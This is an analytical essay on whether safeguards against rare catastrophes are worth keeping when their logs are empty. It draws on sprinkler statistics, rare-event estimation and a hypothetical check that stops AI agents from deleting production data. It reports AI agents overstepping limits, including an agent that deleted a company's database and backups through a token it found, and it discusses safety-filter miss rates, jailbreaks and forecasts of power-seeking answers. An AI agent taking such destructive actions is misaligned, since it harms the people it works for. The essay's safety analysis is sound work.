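# Judging whether safeguards against rare catastrophic actions are worth keeping when they never trigger

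## What can it mean that a safeguard has never triggered?

In safety engineering, a safeguard is any device, rule, check, filter or person whose task is to stop a dangerous action or limit its harm. Examples include a sprinkler and a rule that two people must sign a large payment. Most safeguards trigger occasionally, which gives their owners some sense of their worth. A few guard against rare, very damaging events and may run for years, sometimes for the whole life of a plant or company, without triggering once. They still cost money and slow people down, so eventually someone looking for savings will see that the safeguard has never triggered and ask why the company is paying for it.

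An empty log is weak evidence for either keeping or removing a safeguard. At least five situations produce the same log, and they call for different decisions.

### Demands, triggers and misses

The chemical industry has used safety equipment that rarely triggers for decades, and some of the vocabulary comes from there. A demand is a real situation in which the safeguard ought to act. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *CCPS Process Safety Glossary* also defines it as "an opportunity to act, and thus, to fail." For a sprinkler, a demand is a fire hot enough to open the head above it, and for a circuit breaker, it is a current large enough to overheat the wiring.

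A trigger is any occasion when the safeguard acts, rightly or wrongly. A false alarm is a trigger without a real demand, such as when a breaker cuts the power because a vacuum cleaner drew a harmless surge on starting. A miss is a demand on which the safeguard fails to act, such as when a breaker's contacts have seized and it leaves a shorted cable live. People hear about false alarms because they are annoying, but a miss usually leaves no entry in the safeguard's own log, which lists only the times it acted.

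The same terms apply to software. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by issuing commands to a computer, and some companies put a filter between the agent and the machine. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for the company's coding agent. A second model reads the user's requests and the agent's proposed command, and blocks the command if it is dangerous and the user has not authorised it. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic employees' ordinary work, the filter raised false alarms on 0.4% of the harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic could count those misses only because its staff had collected the 52 cases independently of the filter, from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

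Safeguards that rarely or never trigger are often subject to usage-driven pruning, which means removing controls because records show that people or systems seldom or never use them. This makes sense for most things an organisation maintains. Counting passengers is a fair way to judge a bus route, for example, because a route without passengers serves nobody. But a sprinkler's owner hopes it will never activate, so counting activations is a much worse way to judge it.

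### Five explanations of the same empty log

A safeguard can go years without triggering for several reasons. There may have been nothing that should have triggered it, or there was and the safeguard missed it. The safeguard may not be running at all. Its presence may discourage anyone from trying, or another layer of protection may stop every attempt before it reaches the safeguard.

When a safeguard has never triggered, most people assume that there has been no demand for it, meaning that nothing has happened that required it to act. They are often right. exida's *Mode (Low Demand)* describes safety equipment that meets a demand less than once in every two intervals between its scheduled tests. This is the most common mode of operation in the process industries, so it is ordinary for a safeguard there to go a long time without triggering. If a lack of demand is the true explanation, the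 decision to keep the safeguard depends on how rare a demand is and how bad it would be. If the demand is rare enough or the loss small enough, the owner may be right to stop paying for the safeguard.

Misses are harder to notice, and people produce them as readily as machines. *Anthropic's Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code (2026)* describes a coding study in which the company hired 1,053 paid testers and, partway through each session, replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. In total, 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while the filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more requests. Anthropic has a product to promote, and the testers were working in a test environment with none of their own data at stake, so engineers guarding their own systems may well do better.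 Still, a reviewer who has never refused anything could have seen only safe commands or could have stopped reading them in the first week. Misses can also stay hidden for a while. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, an April 2026 incident at Anthropic went undetected for roughly three months, before the company began reviewing transcripts. An owner who learns that a safeguard has been missing dangerous actions should repair or replace it and look for damage already done.

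A safeguard may never have triggered because it was switched off. According to NFPA Journal (2022), the magazine of the US National Fire Protection Association, sprinklers most often failed to operate because the system had been shut off before the fire. The same can happen with AI filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap of eleven months. The remedy is to switch the safeguard on and disregard the period when it was off as evidence about it.

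If a safeguard works by deterrence, the fact that it has never triggered can be a sign that it is working. Denker (2005) points out in *solving the wrong problem* that a burglar who cannot tell which "beware of dog" signs have a dog behind them will prefer a softer target. Once people know that such a safeguard is gone, they will start making the demands whose absence seemed to justify removing it.

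A safeguard may also never trigger because another one acts first. A sprinkler does not open if someone puts the fire out with an extinguisher first. An AI agent whose account has no permission to delete files will never trigger a filter that looks for deletions. The second safeguard may be redundant, in which case the owner could drop it, or it may be needed when the first one fails. That depends on how reliable the first one is and whether a single fault could disable both.

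All five explanations can apply over the same few years, either one after another or at the same time. A safeguard might not trigger before the spring because no situation requires it, then stay inactive because a software update has disconnected it.

### What a second record can show

Telling these explanations apart requires information from outside the log. British fire services have it, because they record fires whether or not a sprinkler opened. The National Fire Sprinkler Network's *Efficiency and Effectiveness of Sprinkler Systems in the United Kingdom* (2017) used their records for 2011 to 2016. In buildings with sprinklers, the system operated in 945 fires and did not operate in 1,316. Those totals alone make sprinklers look like a bad purchase because they leave out why the systems did not operate. The fire services recorded a reason in 879 of the 1,316 cases, and the reasons roughly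 match the explanations above.

| What the fire services recorded | Fires | Explanation of the silence |
|---|---|---|
| Fire in an area the sprinklers did not cover | 370 | Depends on how one defines the task |
| Too little heat, only smoke, or fire confined to a machine | 127 | No demand |
| Fire out before the sprinklers activated | 13 | Another layer acted first |
| System off, or not set up properly | 22 | Not running |
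| Fault, fire damage to the system, or other failure | 24 | Miss |
| "Other", with no further detail | 323 | Unknown |

Only 46 of these fires have a recorded reason that points to a failure of the system. The analysts arrived at 57 by assuming that the 323 unexplained fires had the same mix of causes as the "other" cases with details, which led to their estimate that sprinklers operate in 94% of the fires where they should. That estimate depends partly on the assumption, because the unexplained fires are more than a third of the total. American figures are close to the British one, though. NFPA Journal gives 92% for fires large enough to activate the system. A later study, summarised by the German fire-protection testing body VdS, also gives 92%. It found that dry-pipe systems, which hold no water until they open, failed to activate in 14% of fires, compared with 7% for wet-pipe systems.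 Two warehouses that have never had a fire would have identical sprinkler logs, even if one were twice as likely as the other to burn.

The 370 fires in uncovered areas are hard to classify. The network's analysts treated them as fires in which nobody could expect the sprinklers to operate. That is reasonable when judging whether sprinklers work where they are installed, but it still means that the sprinklers did not protect those parts of the owner's building.

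A recent software case is similar. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). The hosting company, Railway, already had a safeguard that gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its dashboard (Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*). But the agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent its command directly to Railway's programming interface, where deletion took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through that interface.

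Whether the safeguard missed that deletion depends on what its task was. It did if it was meant to protect customers from deletions they did not intend, but if it was meant only to delay deletions made on the dashboard, it was never called on. For rare catastrophes, the wider definition of the task is safer because the loss is the same whichever route the command takes.

### Two opposite errors

A long record without triggers is some evidence that demands on a safeguard are rare. Budgets are finite and some safeguards do guard against nothing, so the argument that a safeguard is useless because it has never triggered is partly right. But no triggers does not imply no demands, because any of the other four explanations could also account for the record, and no demands so far does not imply none in future. The argument also leaves out the size of the loss, so it applies equally to a safeguard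 against petty theft and one against the end of the company.

Supporters of a safeguard make the same mistake as its critics when they argue that it works because nothing bad has happened. In *Kryponite and garlic*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, Zimmer discusses an old joke about a man in New York who constantly snaps his fingers and tells his psychiatrist that he does it to keep the elephants away. When the psychiatrist objects that there are no elephants in New York, the man replies, "See it is working!" The earlier message that Zimmer was answering had applied the joke to the claim that torture must work because no further attacks had followed it. A safeguard that deters or prevents harm would leave the same peaceful record as a useless one. The joke is funny because everyone already knows that there are no elephants in New York, but a company that has just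 handed its systems to AI agents has no such knowledge of what they will try.

The second error may also increase risk. If a company keeps every check because nobody can prove it useless, people may pay less attention to the few that matter. Anthropic's study of the paid testers suggests this can happen. Each request for permission is a small safeguard, and the testers who had already answered fifty of them caught the fewest dangerous commands. Anthropic also found that, outside the study, users approve 97% of such requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

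### The backup-deletion check

Suppose a large company lets AI agents work on its own computer systems. One check exists only to stop an agent from deleting the company's production data (the live records the business runs on) together with its backups. The check costs $4 million a year, and such a deletion would cost the company $10 billion. The check has not triggered in two years, and a manager has proposed removing it.

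The sums are invented, but agents have made similar deletions, as in the PocketOS case. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) records that Alexey Grigorev, the founder of an online learning community, lost two and a half years of data when a coding agent destroyed live infrastructure and backups during a server migration. Fortune (2025) covered an agent that reportedly wiped a live database during a declared freeze on all changes. That safeguard was only an instruction and did not stop the command. These were small operations. At Anthropic, a larger one, the filter stopped an agent that had tried to kill processes across some two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have torn down hundreds of processors in the middle of training jobs. None of these cases shows how often an agent at the hypothetical company would attempt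 the deletion.

Each of the five explanations could account for the company's two years without a trigger. The agents may never have issued such a command, or their accounts may lack access to the backups. They may avoid deletions because their instructions mention the check. Someone may have moved them to a new interface that the check does not cover. Finally, the check may have missed an attempt that then failed for an unrelated reason, such as an expired password. The company would have noticed a $10 billion loss, but it would not have noticed a failed attempt that passed the check.

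To judge the manager's proposal, the company needs to know how often demands come, how well the safeguard works when one does, how large the loss would be, and what the safeguard costs. The glossary of P2SAC, a process-safety centre at Purdue University, defines risk, in simplified form, as frequency times consequence. exida breaks the frequency down into the rate of demands, the chance that the safeguard fails when one arrives, and any other protective layers behind it. The cost should include delays and false alarms as well as the annual bill. The example gives the cost and the loss, but the company does not know how often its agents would attempt the deletion or how reliably the check would stop them. The manager's only evidence on either point is two years without a trigger.

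## How much do zero triggers tell us about how often the danger arises?

If the check had been stopping a deletion every week, its log would hold about a hundred entries after two years, so an empty log rules out a rate that high. But the highest rate that remains plausible, which a standard statistical method gives, is still surprisingly high.

### The rule of three

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that drops a safeguard. Beds with heart monitors are scarce, so the hospital starts putting low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After six months and 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. The risk is clearly low, but 100 patients are too few to show that it is zero.

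To see how high the risk could still be, let p be each patient's chance of a cardiac arrest, and assume that what happens to one patient has no bearing on the others. The chance that one patient has no arrest is 1 − p, and the chance that n patients in a row have none is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The highest value they cannot rule out is the solution of

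(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is close to 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. For the hospital's 100 patients, this rule gives a limit of 3%, and the exact limit is 2.95%.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for doctors in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications. They recommended it for more than 30 cases, because the approximation is rougher with fewer. With ten cases, it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

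A company usually measures a safeguard's record in years. If triggers arrive at random at a steady average of r a year, the chance of none in T years is e^(−rT). That chance is 5% when r is about 3/T, which is the 95% upper limit on the rate. After two years without a trigger, the limit is therefore about 1.5 triggers a year. A check that stopped an average of three deletions every two years would still have a 5% chance of stopping none in a two-year period.

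The 1.5 is an upper limit, not an estimate. The manager could fairly point out that a rate of zero fits the log best, but the limit is far above the rates that matter. With a $10 billion loss and a cost of $4 million a year, the check breaks even if it stops one deletion every 2,500 years. The company would need 7,500 years without a trigger to bring the limit down to that rate.

Counting commands instead of years does not lower the limit. If the agents issued 20 million commands over the two years, the limit is 3 in 20 million per command, which at 10 million commands a year is again 1.5 a year. But commands are the better unit when the workload is changing. If the company doubles its use of agents next year, the limit for that year rises to 3.

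### Catches and demands

The limit of 1.5 applies to the catch rate, the number of real dangerous actions the check stops per year. It does not apply to the demand rate, the number that arise per year, because the log leaves out misses. The catch rate equals the demand rate times the chance that the check works. If the check works half the time, the empty log is consistent with up to three demands a year, and if it works one time in ten, with up to fifteen. If the check was never running, the log puts no limit on demands.

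The company also knows that it still has its data, so catches and disasters together cannot plausibly have averaged more than 1.5 a year. That limit doesn't cover attempts that the safeguard missed but that caused no disaster. A company whose safeguard protects against data theft could not be as sure, because it might not learn of a successful theft for years.

Better logs would make it easier to estimate how often the danger arises, and cautious assumptions are a poor substitute for them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor in a self-driving car that either allows a manoeuvre or intervenes. Some logs record that the monitor made a mistake but not whether it braked unnecessarily or failed to brake when it should have. Salako and Muhammad found that assessors who try to use such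 data conservatively can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions. Even a detailed log needs interpretation, since a safe outcome after braking does not prove that the car had to brake. A log that records only a check's own triggers contains less information than any of these.

### What the company believed beforehand

A manager cannot use the limit of 1.5 in a budget, because multiplying it by $10 billion gives an expected loss of $15 billion a year, which nobody at the company would believe. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper 95% bounds, which people adopt to be conservative, can backfire when used in later decisions. It recommends instead openly stating what one already believed about the rate, then updating that belief on the evidence.

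In Bayesian statistics, the starting belief is a prior, a probability distribution over the possible rates. The Gamma distribution is a convenient prior for rates. It has a shape, a, and a weight in years, b, and its mean is a/b. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) gives the rule for updating it. After x events in t years, the mean becomes (a + x)/(b + t). Suppose the company's engineers look at deletions elsewhere and choose a shape of 1 and a weight of 100 years, which gives an estimate of one catch in 100 years. After two years without a catch, the estimate becomes one in 102 years. Those two years are all the evidence the manager has, and they justify lowering the estimate by about 2%.

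A single catch would have moved the estimate much further, to 2/102, or one every 51 years. The table gives the same calculation for other priors with a shape of 1.

| Estimate beforehand | After two silent years | After two years with one catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a year | 1 in 3 years | 2 in 3 years |
| 1 in 10 years | 1 in 12 years | 1 in 6 years |
| 1 in 100 years | 1 in 102 years | 1 in 51 years |
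| 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 1,002 years | 1 in 501 years |

Two years without a catch tell someone who expected one every year a good deal, but tell someone who already thought catches were rare almost nothing. The chance of two such years is 98% if catches happen once in 100 years and 99.8% if they happen once in 1,000 years, which is too small a difference to show which rate is right. If the manager and a critic start out disagreeing by a factor of ten about how often a rare event happens, they will still disagree by nearly a factor of ten after reading the log.

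Laplace's rule of succession is the classic attempt to avoid the argument over priors by claiming to have no opinion. It treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start, and after n trials without an event it puts the chance of one on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which comes from work at BMW, applies the rule to a sensor that has missed none of 1,000 pedestrians and gets a failure probability of 1/1002. That is sensible with a thousand trials. With two years as two trials, the rule gives the company a one-in-four chance of a catch next year. If each day is a trial, the chance over the next year is one in three. The rule would give the same answers for a check against meteorites, because it takes no account of how likely the danger seemed beforehand.

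The same problem arises in continuous time. Littlewood and Strigini show that an observer who starts by treating all rates as equally likely, then sees no failures for a period T, should expect even odds of no failures for another period of the same length. The 95% upper limit on the rate under this uniform prior is 3/T, so the rule of three matches a particular prior rather than no prior. After two years without a catch, the mean rate under that prior is one catch every two years. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians also use to represent ignorance, halves the rate to one every four years. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* gives such conflicts between supposedly neutral priors as a reason for using real information.

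Other companies' records are the best source of real information. If 500 firms had each run similar agents for two years, their pooled record would cover 1,000 years, and even if it contained no attempts, it would lower the limit to three attempts in 1,000 years. But Littlewood and Strigini point out that such arguments hold only when the new case closely resembles the old ones, and that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two pieces of software are.

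### Committing to less

Engineers may reasonably refuse to specify a full probability distribution for the rate of something that has never happened. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop, Strigini, Zhao and others developed for safety-critical software, lets them specify much less. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) explains the method for underwater robots. An assessor might say only that she is 90% confident a robot in a given state cannot fail catastrophically. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the most pessimistic result after accounting for the evidence.

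Strigini and Povyakalo proved that this worst prior puts 90% of the belief on a failure probability of zero and the remaining 10% on a single value, close to 1/(n + 1) after n trials without a failure. A much higher value would probably have caused a failure already, and a much lower one would do less harm. If θ is the assessor's confidence that failure is impossible, the expected failure probability is below roughly (1 − θ)/θ × 0.37/n. In a simulation with 90% confidence and 49 missions without a catastrophe, Zhao and colleagues obtained a value of 3.2 in 100,000. They had set the true probability at 1 in 100,000, so the method overestimated the risk by a factor of about three.

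The same reasoning applies to years of operation. If the company was 90% confident beforehand that its check would never have anything to catch, then after two years without a trigger it should expect, at worst, about one catch in 50 years. At 99% confidence, the worst case is about one in 540 years. To push it below the break-even rate of one in 2,500 years, the company would have to be about 99.8% confident before looking at the log. The manager might have good grounds for that confidence, for instance if the agents' accounts have no access to the backups, but those grounds can't include the two years without a trigger.

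### Why longer testing rarely settles it

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, when regulators wanted fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and an aircraft has many critical systems.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center calculated how long it would take to demonstrate a system's reliability by testing it. Their example is a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or one failure every ten billion hours on average. A single copy would run for an average of 1,141,550 years before failing. With ten thousand copies running at once, the first failure would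 take an average of 114 years. One failure would still be weak evidence, so a serious test would take longer.

Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian analysis. An observer with no prior opinion has to see software run for a billion hours without failure before giving even odds that it will run for another billion. A strong prior belief shortens the wait, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior. In one of their examples, testers who have run the software for 1,000 hours can claim even odds of a million hours without failure if their prior already gave it a 46% chance of lasting that long.

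An AI agent that tries to delete the company's data has failed in much the same sense, so the same arithmetic applies. Rare causes can also add up. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation. A system with 5,000 such faults would fail about once a year, usually because of a fault nobody had seen before. An agent may likewise have many separate routes to the same deletion, each very unlikely on its own.

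Engineers sometimes overcome the limit by testing the parts of a system and calculating the reliability of the whole. In the BMW illustration, three sensors missed zero, one and two of 1,000 pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect someone. If the sensors fail independently, the chance that the car fails to brake is about 1.1 in 100,000. Showing that by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 successful stops, so assuming independence reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

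Wrongly assuming that failures are independent can make joint failures seem much rarer than they are. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Testing may not reveal this when joint failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli imagine two versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they were independent, they would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure at all. A language model that checks another language model's commands may also fail when the other does, since both may misread the same situation.

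Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, returned to the question and found their basic message still valid. Cheaper computing had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt was now whether the test equipment, and whatever judged the answers, could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit for all software, since how much one can show depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

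Butler and Finelli calculate, however, that 16 days of testing could show that a system meets the same demanding target if it receives one input a month and testers can try each input in a tenth of a second. A check that is rarely needed is similar, so planted tests can measure fairly quickly how often it would fail when needed, but not how often the agents will attempt a deletion.

### When past years stop counting

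All of these calculations assume a steady rate and independent events. Salako and Muhammad say independence is at best approximate for successive decisions by a car's software. The assumption fits an AI agent's commands even less well, because each command depends on the last.

Strictly, a company that replaces the model behind its agents starts a new record. If the current model arrived four months ago, T is a third of a year and the limit is nine catches a year instead of 1.5. That limit is too pessimistic if the new model resembles the old one, and the old record can still inform the prior. Some of the work that Salako and Muhammad review uses evidence from before a change in this way, assuming that the change was an improvement. Littlewood and Strigini give a reason to be wary of that assumption in software, where a repair can introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. But a new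 model may also be less prone to reckless deletions than its predecessor, in which case the old record makes the danger look greater than it is.

New users and new tasks matter as much as new models. Littlewood and Strigini observe that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. Two years without a trigger while agents tidied documentation are poor evidence of how often the danger arises when agents migrate servers, even if the model, the check and the company are the same.

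A long record without triggers is weaker evidence if dangerous attempts come in clusters. An agent that has decided a database is obsolete may try ten ways of deleting it in one afternoon. The rule of three then limits such afternoons to 1.5 a year, which could mean fifteen attempts. A faulty update or malicious document that reaches every agent at once could cause hundreds of attempts in an hour after years with none. Near-identical commands are also not independent, so a million of them provide much less evidence than a million independent trials.

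Adversaries are even harder to include in the calculation, because they choose when to act. Someone who wants to destroy the company's data may wait until the agents have wider access or the company removes a safeguard. The past rate of attacks then reflects what attackers could gain in the past, and it can change as soon as the company's defences change.

Some catastrophes would also leave nobody to record them. If losing its data would finish a company, then no company still in business has had such a loss, however common those losses are. People disagree about how much survivors can infer from their own survival, but a survey that includes only survivors understates the danger. Counting the firms that failed corrects this for losses that finish a single firm, but no similar correction is possible for a catastrophe that would strike everyone. In either case, catches stay on record, because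 a company that stops a fatal command is still there to log it. A log with no catches is therefore still evidence that the danger is rare if the check works, but not if the check would have missed every case.

### Better evidence than an empty log

Before drawing conclusions from an absence of events, one can calculate how likely that absence was anyway. Mao (2026), in *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure*, shows what happens without this calculation. Mao had three small language models call a software tool repeatedly, made the tool fail at random at eight different rates, and measured how fully the models explained the failures. The hypothesis was that explanations would grow longer as failures became rarer, then collapse when failures were very rare.

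At the three lowest rates, between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, the experiment had 90 cells, each a different combination of model, rate and experimental conditions. Each cell ran for 50 trials, and none recorded a failure. At a failure rate of p, the chance of a cell recording no failures is (1 − p)^50, which predicts 28.5, 29.3 and 29.9 empty cells out of 30 at the three rates. Mao observed 30 out of 30 at each. On a graph this looked like the predicted collapse, but it was caused by the size of the experiment and had nothing to do with the models.

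Mao calls this the empty-tail artifact. When a second run forced one failure in each cell, the explanations at those rates averaged 17 to 19 words, which was below the peak of 28 but not a collapse, and in a regression the whole curve was indistinguishable from a flat line. The original 90 cells are probably also weaker evidence than they seem, because all the cells at a given rate shared one random seed and may well have had identical schedules of failures.

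The manager's log likewise contains no observations of the rare event. If 100 companies each had a true rate of one catch per 100 years, about 98 of them would have an empty log after two years.

Counting whether an event happened leaves out how close it came to happening. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to measure some of this missing information. A language model chooses its output partly at random, so a request that it refuses today may have, say, a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues call this chance the request's elicitation probability. They measure it by sampling many answers to the same request or, with less compute, by calculating the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer. A test can therefore produce hundreds of these probabilities even when nothing goes wrong.

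The requests with the highest probabilities account for much of the risk, and Jones and colleagues use only the top ten in their forecast. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the score against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that the far end of this plot is close to a straight line for many distributions. The researchers fit a line through the ten points and extend it to the number of requests the model will receive in use.

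They tested the method on requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to make forecasts for 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast of the worst request's probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000. Forecasts that are too low create false security, and the method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. The method also did fairly well on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, although a model's answers to such questions may differ from how it acts at work.

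The company could use this method on its agents by measuring how probable a deletion command is in each of 1,000 typical tasks. That would stretch the method, because going from 1,000 tasks to 10 million commands a year means extrapolating by a factor of 10,000, and Jones and colleagues tested factors only up to about 1,000. They also assumed that requests in use come from the same population as those in the test and that adversaries do not adapt, so the forecast shares some of the weaknesses of a log with no triggers. Unlike the log, it can warn the company before the first deletion. Even small probabilities matter, because a million commands that each have a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster together carry a 63% chance of at least one.

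Another method, subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for more than two decades, breaks a rare event into stages, each fairly common among the cases that reached the stage before. If each stage has a one-in-ten chance, an event with five stages has a probability of one in 100,000. According to *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026), estimating such a probability takes about 100,000 samples with this method, compared with ten million by plain counting.

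The usual obstacle is defining what counts as closer to failure. SCARCE learns this from labelled examples, by measuring how near a case lies to known failures in a neural network's internal representation. Wang and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its own rules, in a simulated population where at least one user in 1,000 was hostile. The estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about 28%, so the true accuracy could be much worse. The method also needs examples of the failure, so a company that has never seen one would have to construct them.

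The idea of stages works for the backup-deletion check even without the learned part. Suppose one agent session in 100 works on production systems, one in 100 of those deletes something, one in 100 of those deletes live records, and one in 100 of those goes on to delete the backups. The whole sequence then happens once in 100 million sessions, or once a century at a million sessions a year. The company will probably never observe the whole sequence, but it can count the early stages in its ordinary logs. To estimate the later stages, it can take sessions that got part of the way, rerun them many times on a copy of its systems, and record how many go further.

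## When is a safeguard worth its cost if it may never trigger?

The hypothetical company can calculate how often its backup-deletion check would have to stop a real deletion to pay for itself, even though it does not know how often that will happen. In purely financial terms, a safeguard is worth keeping if

catch rate × loss > running cost + cost of false alarms

False alarms usually cost little for a safeguard that has never triggered, because a false alarm is also a trigger. Two years with an empty log put an upper limit of 1.5 a year on both false alarms and catches. By contrast, at the 0.4% rate of wrongly blocked commands that Anthropic measured for its coding agent, a filter checking ten million commands a year would raise 40,000 false alarms, which would cost $2 million if each took $50 of an engineer's time. The backup-deletion check has no such cost, so it breaks even at $4 million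 divided by $10 billion, or one catch in 2,500 years.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Knight Capital, an American trading firm whose automated system lost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2012. The paper assumes that automatic halts and human approval of unusual orders would have cut the chance of a fault causing serious harm from 90% to 15%, with about $500 million at stake. It also uses a 98% chance that the system would fail, which fits a firm already known to have had the accident. With these figures, oversight costing $1 million to $5 million a year looks like a bargain. A firm deciding in advance needs the yearly chance of a fault instead. On the paper's other figures, oversight saves an average of $375 million per fault, so at $5 million a year it pays for itself if a fault occurs at least once every 75 years.

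### How many silent years justify removal

Suppose the manager has no evidence except the empty log. After T years without a trigger, the 95% upper limit on the catch rate is 3/T. The log alone shows that the safeguard is not worth its cost only if it would lose money even at that limit. With L for the loss and C for the total annual cost, this means 3/T × L < C, or

T > 3L/C

| Loss | Annual cost | Break-even catch rate | Silence needed |
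|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $40,000 | 4 a year | 9 months |
| $1 million | $40,000 | 1 in 25 years | 75 years |
| $100 million | $400,000 | 1 in 250 years | 750 years |
| $10 billion | $4 million | 1 in 2,500 years | 7,500 years |

Removing safeguards that never trigger is therefore sound when the losses they prevent are small. If a company pays $40,000 a year for a second signature on refunds, and a bad refund costs it $10,000, the signature has to stop four bad refunds a year to break even. Nine months without a catch is good evidence that it stops fewer. The same reasoning fails for the backup-deletion check because the manager would need 7,500 years of records, which no company will ever have. Even at 50% confidence instead of 95%, the manager would need more than 1,700 years.

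The formula also means that the lack of triggers alone justifies removing a safeguard only when T × C, the total spent on it, exceeds three times the loss. For the company's check, that threshold is $30 billion.

Counting the 20 million commands instead of the two years does not help the manager either, because the cost per command is correspondingly small. At ten million commands a year, the check costs 40 cents per command. The upper limit of 3 in 20 million, multiplied by $10 billion, gives a possible loss of $1,500 per command. If the agents issued 100 million commands a year for the same annual bill, the figures would be 4 cents and $150, which have the same ratio. If the bill grew with the number of commands, the company would reach the required number of commands without a trigger in fewer years, but it would still have to spend the same $30 billion first.

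### Upper limit or best estimate

If a safeguard fails this test, the log is not enough to determine whether it is worth keeping, and the upper limit is a poor guide to what the company should do next.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2002) examines a case in which scientists drew too much comfort from such a limit. Before the RHIC particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, some people worried that it might create "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert the Earth into strange matter. Similar collisions happen in nature, so physicists used the survival of the Moon and the observed rate of exploding stars to calculate an upper limit on the risk. One group put the chance of catastrophe over ten years below 2 in 100 million and called this limit "safe and stringent". Kent multiplied that limit by the world's population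 of six billion to get up to 120 expected deaths, which he thought no government would have knowingly accepted.

Kent's figure of 120 deaths assumed that the risk was as high as the limit allowed. The true risk could have been zero, since the limit came from something that had not happened. To judge whether a limit is reassuring enough by itself, Kent asks whether one would go ahead if the risk were exactly that high. RHIC's limits failed this test, although the physicists also had theoretical arguments against strangelets, which Kent did not dispute. The manager's log fails too, since 1.5 catches a year would be worth $15 billion, so the manager also needs some other argument.

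The company should use its expected catch rate to decide whether to keep the check. The engineers in the earlier example estimated one catch in 100 years, then lowered that to one in 102 after two years without a catch. Multiplying that rate by $10 billion makes the check worth $98 million a year, about 25 times its cost. If they had initially estimated one catch in 1,000 years, the check would still be worth about $10 million a year. At one in 10,000 years, it would be worth $1 million a year, and the company should remove it. Two years without a catch would change the decision only for someone whose initial estimate was between one in 2,498 and one in 2,500 years.

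The upper limit has a narrower use, which is to judge whether the record would convince someone who does not share the company's beliefs, such as a regulator. If the company used the limit to set budgets, it would make the mistake of keeping every safeguard.

A safeguard can be worth more to its owner than its expected value. Kent notes that people are usually averse to risk, which is why it can be rational to buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit. If losing $10 billion would bankrupt the company, the check is worth more to it than $98 million a year.

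The estimate should also allow for mistakes in the reasoning behind it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument that produced it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

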